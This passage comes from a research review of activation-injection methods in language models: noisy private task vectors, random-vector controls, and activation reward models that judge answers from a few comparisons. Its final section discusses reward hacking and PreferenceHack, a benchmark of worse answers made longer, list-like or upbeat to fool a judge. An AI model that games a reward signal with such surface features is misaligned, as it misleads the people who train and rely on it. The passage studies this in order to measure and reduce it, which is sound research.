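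The noise doesn't necessarily destroy the information, though, because it is spread over 4,096 directions and is typically only 0.2 to 0.3 in any one of them. Suppose the average has length 0.8 and a later layer responds only to the average's direction. That layer receives 0.8, give or take about 0.3, which is a clear signal. In reality, the later layers respond to many directions, so they also receive a long random vector that is unrelated to the task and is the same for every question.

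If accuracy depended on the content of the average, it should rise as the noise shrinks. More groups reduce the noise, so the earlier VizWiz results for different numbers of groups can test this. The noise lengths below use the tighter calculation, and the ± figures show the spread between seeds.

| Groups | Length of the noise in each layer | Longest possible average | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
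| 50 | 27 | 1 | 49.8 ± 8.6 |
| 100 | 13.5 | 1 | 49.1 ± 10.3 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 1 | 50.6 ± 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 48.7 ± 5.9 |

Accuracy stays about the same, 14 or 15 points above the score without examples, even though the noise vector becomes 20 times shorter. This suggests that part of the gain comes from which heads the software overwrites, regardless of what it writes into them. In the version without public data, the search for heads uses the noisy averages, so it can pick heads where this particular random vector happens to help, or heads whose own output was lowering accuracy.

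This is an inference, and some of the results count against it. Accuracy approached that of ordinary MTV when Ngong and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to 5. That leaves about as much noise as using 500 groups with $\varepsilon = 1$, where accuracy was 50.6%, so the two tests don't quite agree. The spreads are also unreliable. Apparently identical settings gave 49.1 ± 10.3 in one test and 52.0 ± 1.2 in another. One figure for the version without public data, 77.2%, is so far above the rest that it is probably a misprint.

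One could settle the question by setting the averages to zero, adding the same noise and searching for heads again, but neither Ngong and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such a test.

If the averages do matter, injecting into fewer layers would protect them better, because the sensitivity grows with the square root of the number of layers. Going from 32 layers to 11 would cut the private method's noise by about 41%. Park and colleagues tested SITE with fewer layers, without noise, on the 57 short text tasks. Accuracy was 90.0% with all 32 layers, 84.9% with only the middle 11, and 44.4% with only the last 11. Goel and colleagues also steer only some layers. Their noise has a standard deviation of 0.02. In a 4,096-entry hidden state, that noise has a length of about 1.3, close to the length of the vector it protects. They report little loss of performance on seven behaviours, such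 as flattering the user or refusing requests.

### Tests with uninformative vectors

Park and colleagues ran the closest existing test, in which random vectors with trained head weights gave 86% of SITE's improvement. The result supports the inference about the private averages, although the test used text tasks, and gradient descent instead of REINFORCE.

Whether random vectors help depends on where they are injected. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) built function vectors from the heads with the least causal effect on the answer. These did no better than the baselines, and vectors from heads with negative effects often did worse. In that study, nobody searched for places where the uninformative vectors would help, whereas Park and colleagues trained their head weights on labelled answers.

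Good averages can also fail when injected into the wrong heads, as Park and colleagues showed by swapping masks between tasks. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy on English-to-French translation fell from 85.6% to 0% when the averages were injected into the heads chosen for finding an organisation's name.

*Attention Mean Fields* separates the two choices more systematically by combining two ways of choosing heads with two ways of building the vector. Neither way of building the vector was better overall. The best combination for a task almost always took the heads from one method and the vector from the other. Comparing two complete methods, such as MTV and STV, can therefore hide that one chooses better heads and the other builds better vectors.

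Research on soft prompts, which are trained vectors used in place of prompt tokens, has found a similar result. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), untrained random vectors performed about as well as trained ones on reasoning problems. The proposed explanation is that random vectors make the start of the model's answer more varied, so repeated attempts are more likely to include a correct one. That wouldn't explain a gain on VizWiz from a single short answer, but here too, a control with random vectors changed how much of the gain could be attributed to training.

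### A judge made from a few comparisons

Injected averages can also make a model judge answers. Developers often train language models using a reward model, which scores answers by how well they match people's preferences. Training a reward model normally takes a large set of human comparisons. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) uses at most 130 comparisons per category and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

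The method follows the same steps as MTV. In each example, the task is either to pick which of two answers to a question better meets a stated criterion or to decide whether a single answer meets it. To score a new answer, the researchers inject the averages, ask the model whether the answer meets the criterion, and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. A fixed vector seems well suited to this task because the criterion stays the same and the reply is a single word.

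They tested two vision-language models on RewardBench, a set of text questions with one better and one worse answer each. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, no examples | 50.1 | 49.1 |
| Written verdict, no examples | 72.0 | 57.9 |
| Written verdict, 8 examples in the prompt | 74.6 | 50.7 |
| Majority of three written verdicts | 71.5 | 57.7 |
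| Sparse attention vectors | 74.5 | 64.5 |
| Activation reward model | 77.2 | 68.8 |

Sparse attention vectors use examples to find heads whose activations can classify an answer directly, without injection. The activation reward model was the most accurate of these methods for both models, though GPT-4o reached 87.6% without injection.

Injection raised Qwen's accuracy by 27 points compared with reading token probabilities from the unmodified model. But Qwen could already get 22 of those points without injection by writing out a verdict, so most of the gain comes from getting the model to express a judgement it could already make. The other 5 points are better evidence that the examples improved the judgement itself.

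The number of examples made little difference. Qwen scored 76.1% with 12 examples, 76.7% with 20, 76.0% with 40, 76.9% with 80 and 77.2% with 130. The paper describes this as performance scaling with the number of examples, but 12 examples gave more than three-quarters of the improvement over a written verdict without examples. Putting more examples in each prompt didn't help either, unlike with MTV on VizWiz. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 68.8% with two per prompt to about 65% with four or eight. Qwen's stayed between 75% and 76% with two, four and twelve. (The row for Qwen with eight is identical to LLaVA's row for four, so it must be a copying error.)

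LoRA fine-tuning on 130 examples gave 73.6%, less than the injection with 12 examples. But the fine-tuning made only three passes through the examples, while the search for heads ran for 600 steps, so longer fine-tuning might have closed the gap.

On a second benchmark that includes images, LLaVA's overall accuracy rose from 48.0% with written verdicts to 53.8% with injection. All of the gain came from the safety questions, where accuracy rose from 4.9% to 81.6%. Since each question has two possible answers, a score of 4.9% means that the model either consistently preferred the unsafe answer or often failed to give a usable verdict. In the other six categories, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, injection lowered accuracy by a few points at most. The paper's explanation, which fits the limits of a single average, is that a few examples can define what is safe but can't cover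 a subject as varied as mathematics.

### Answers written to fool the judge

A reward model may give higher scores to answers with features that have little to do with quality, such as length. A model trained to maximise those scores can then learn to produce these features instead of better answers, which is known as reward hacking. To test this, the researchers built PreferenceHack, in which GPT-4o-mini rewrote or generated the worse answers so that they were longer, more list-like or more upbeat. For each of six types, they used 80 pairs as examples and 920 for testing. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which Qwen chose the better answer, with GPT-4o for comparison.

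| The worse answer is | Written verdict, no examples | 8 examples in the prompt | Token probabilities, no examples | Activation reward model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 1.4 | 8.7 | 17.7 | 78.4 | 3.9 |
| A list | 41.6 | 47.4 | 50.7 | 68.3 | 48.0 |
| Upbeat | 88.7 | 87.3 | 93.6 | 96.7 | 92.4 |
| Longer, about an image | 18.8 | 25.4 | 35.2 | 84.3 | 22.4 |
| A list, about an image | 48.3 | 53.9 | 58.4 | 75.5 | 55.8 |
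| Upbeat, about an image | 82.2 | 80.6 | 88.3 | 91.8 | 87.7 |

The injection must have changed how the model compares longer answers. The two answers appear in random order, so making the model more likely to reply "A" would not have helped. The change on longer answers is stronger evidence of a real change in behaviour than a higher score on VizWiz, where the answer format explains much of the gain.

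This result doesn't show that the model learned to ignore length, however, because the longer answer is the worse one in every pair, in the examples and the test. A judge that had learned only to prefer shorter answers would score almost 100%, and would then be just as easy to fool with a short wrong answer. A fairer test would include pairs where the longer answer is better.

The longer text answers may not be worse. Each question asks for a summary of a Reddit post. The "better" answer is a person's short summary, and the "worse" one is a wordy summary of about five sentences that GPT-4o-mini wrote with instructions not to add any facts. It may be reasonable for a judge to prefer the fuller summary, even though the benchmark labels it worse. The image pairs are more convincing because the longer caption also describes the image wrongly.

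The examples for each type of bias also show the same kind of bias as the test, so someone has to notice a bias and collect examples of it before the method can correct it. The paper doesn't report whether a vector made to counter length bias also reduces list bias, or whether it makes the model a worse judge of ordinary answers. It also doesn't use the scores to train another model, which is where reward hacking would normally appear.
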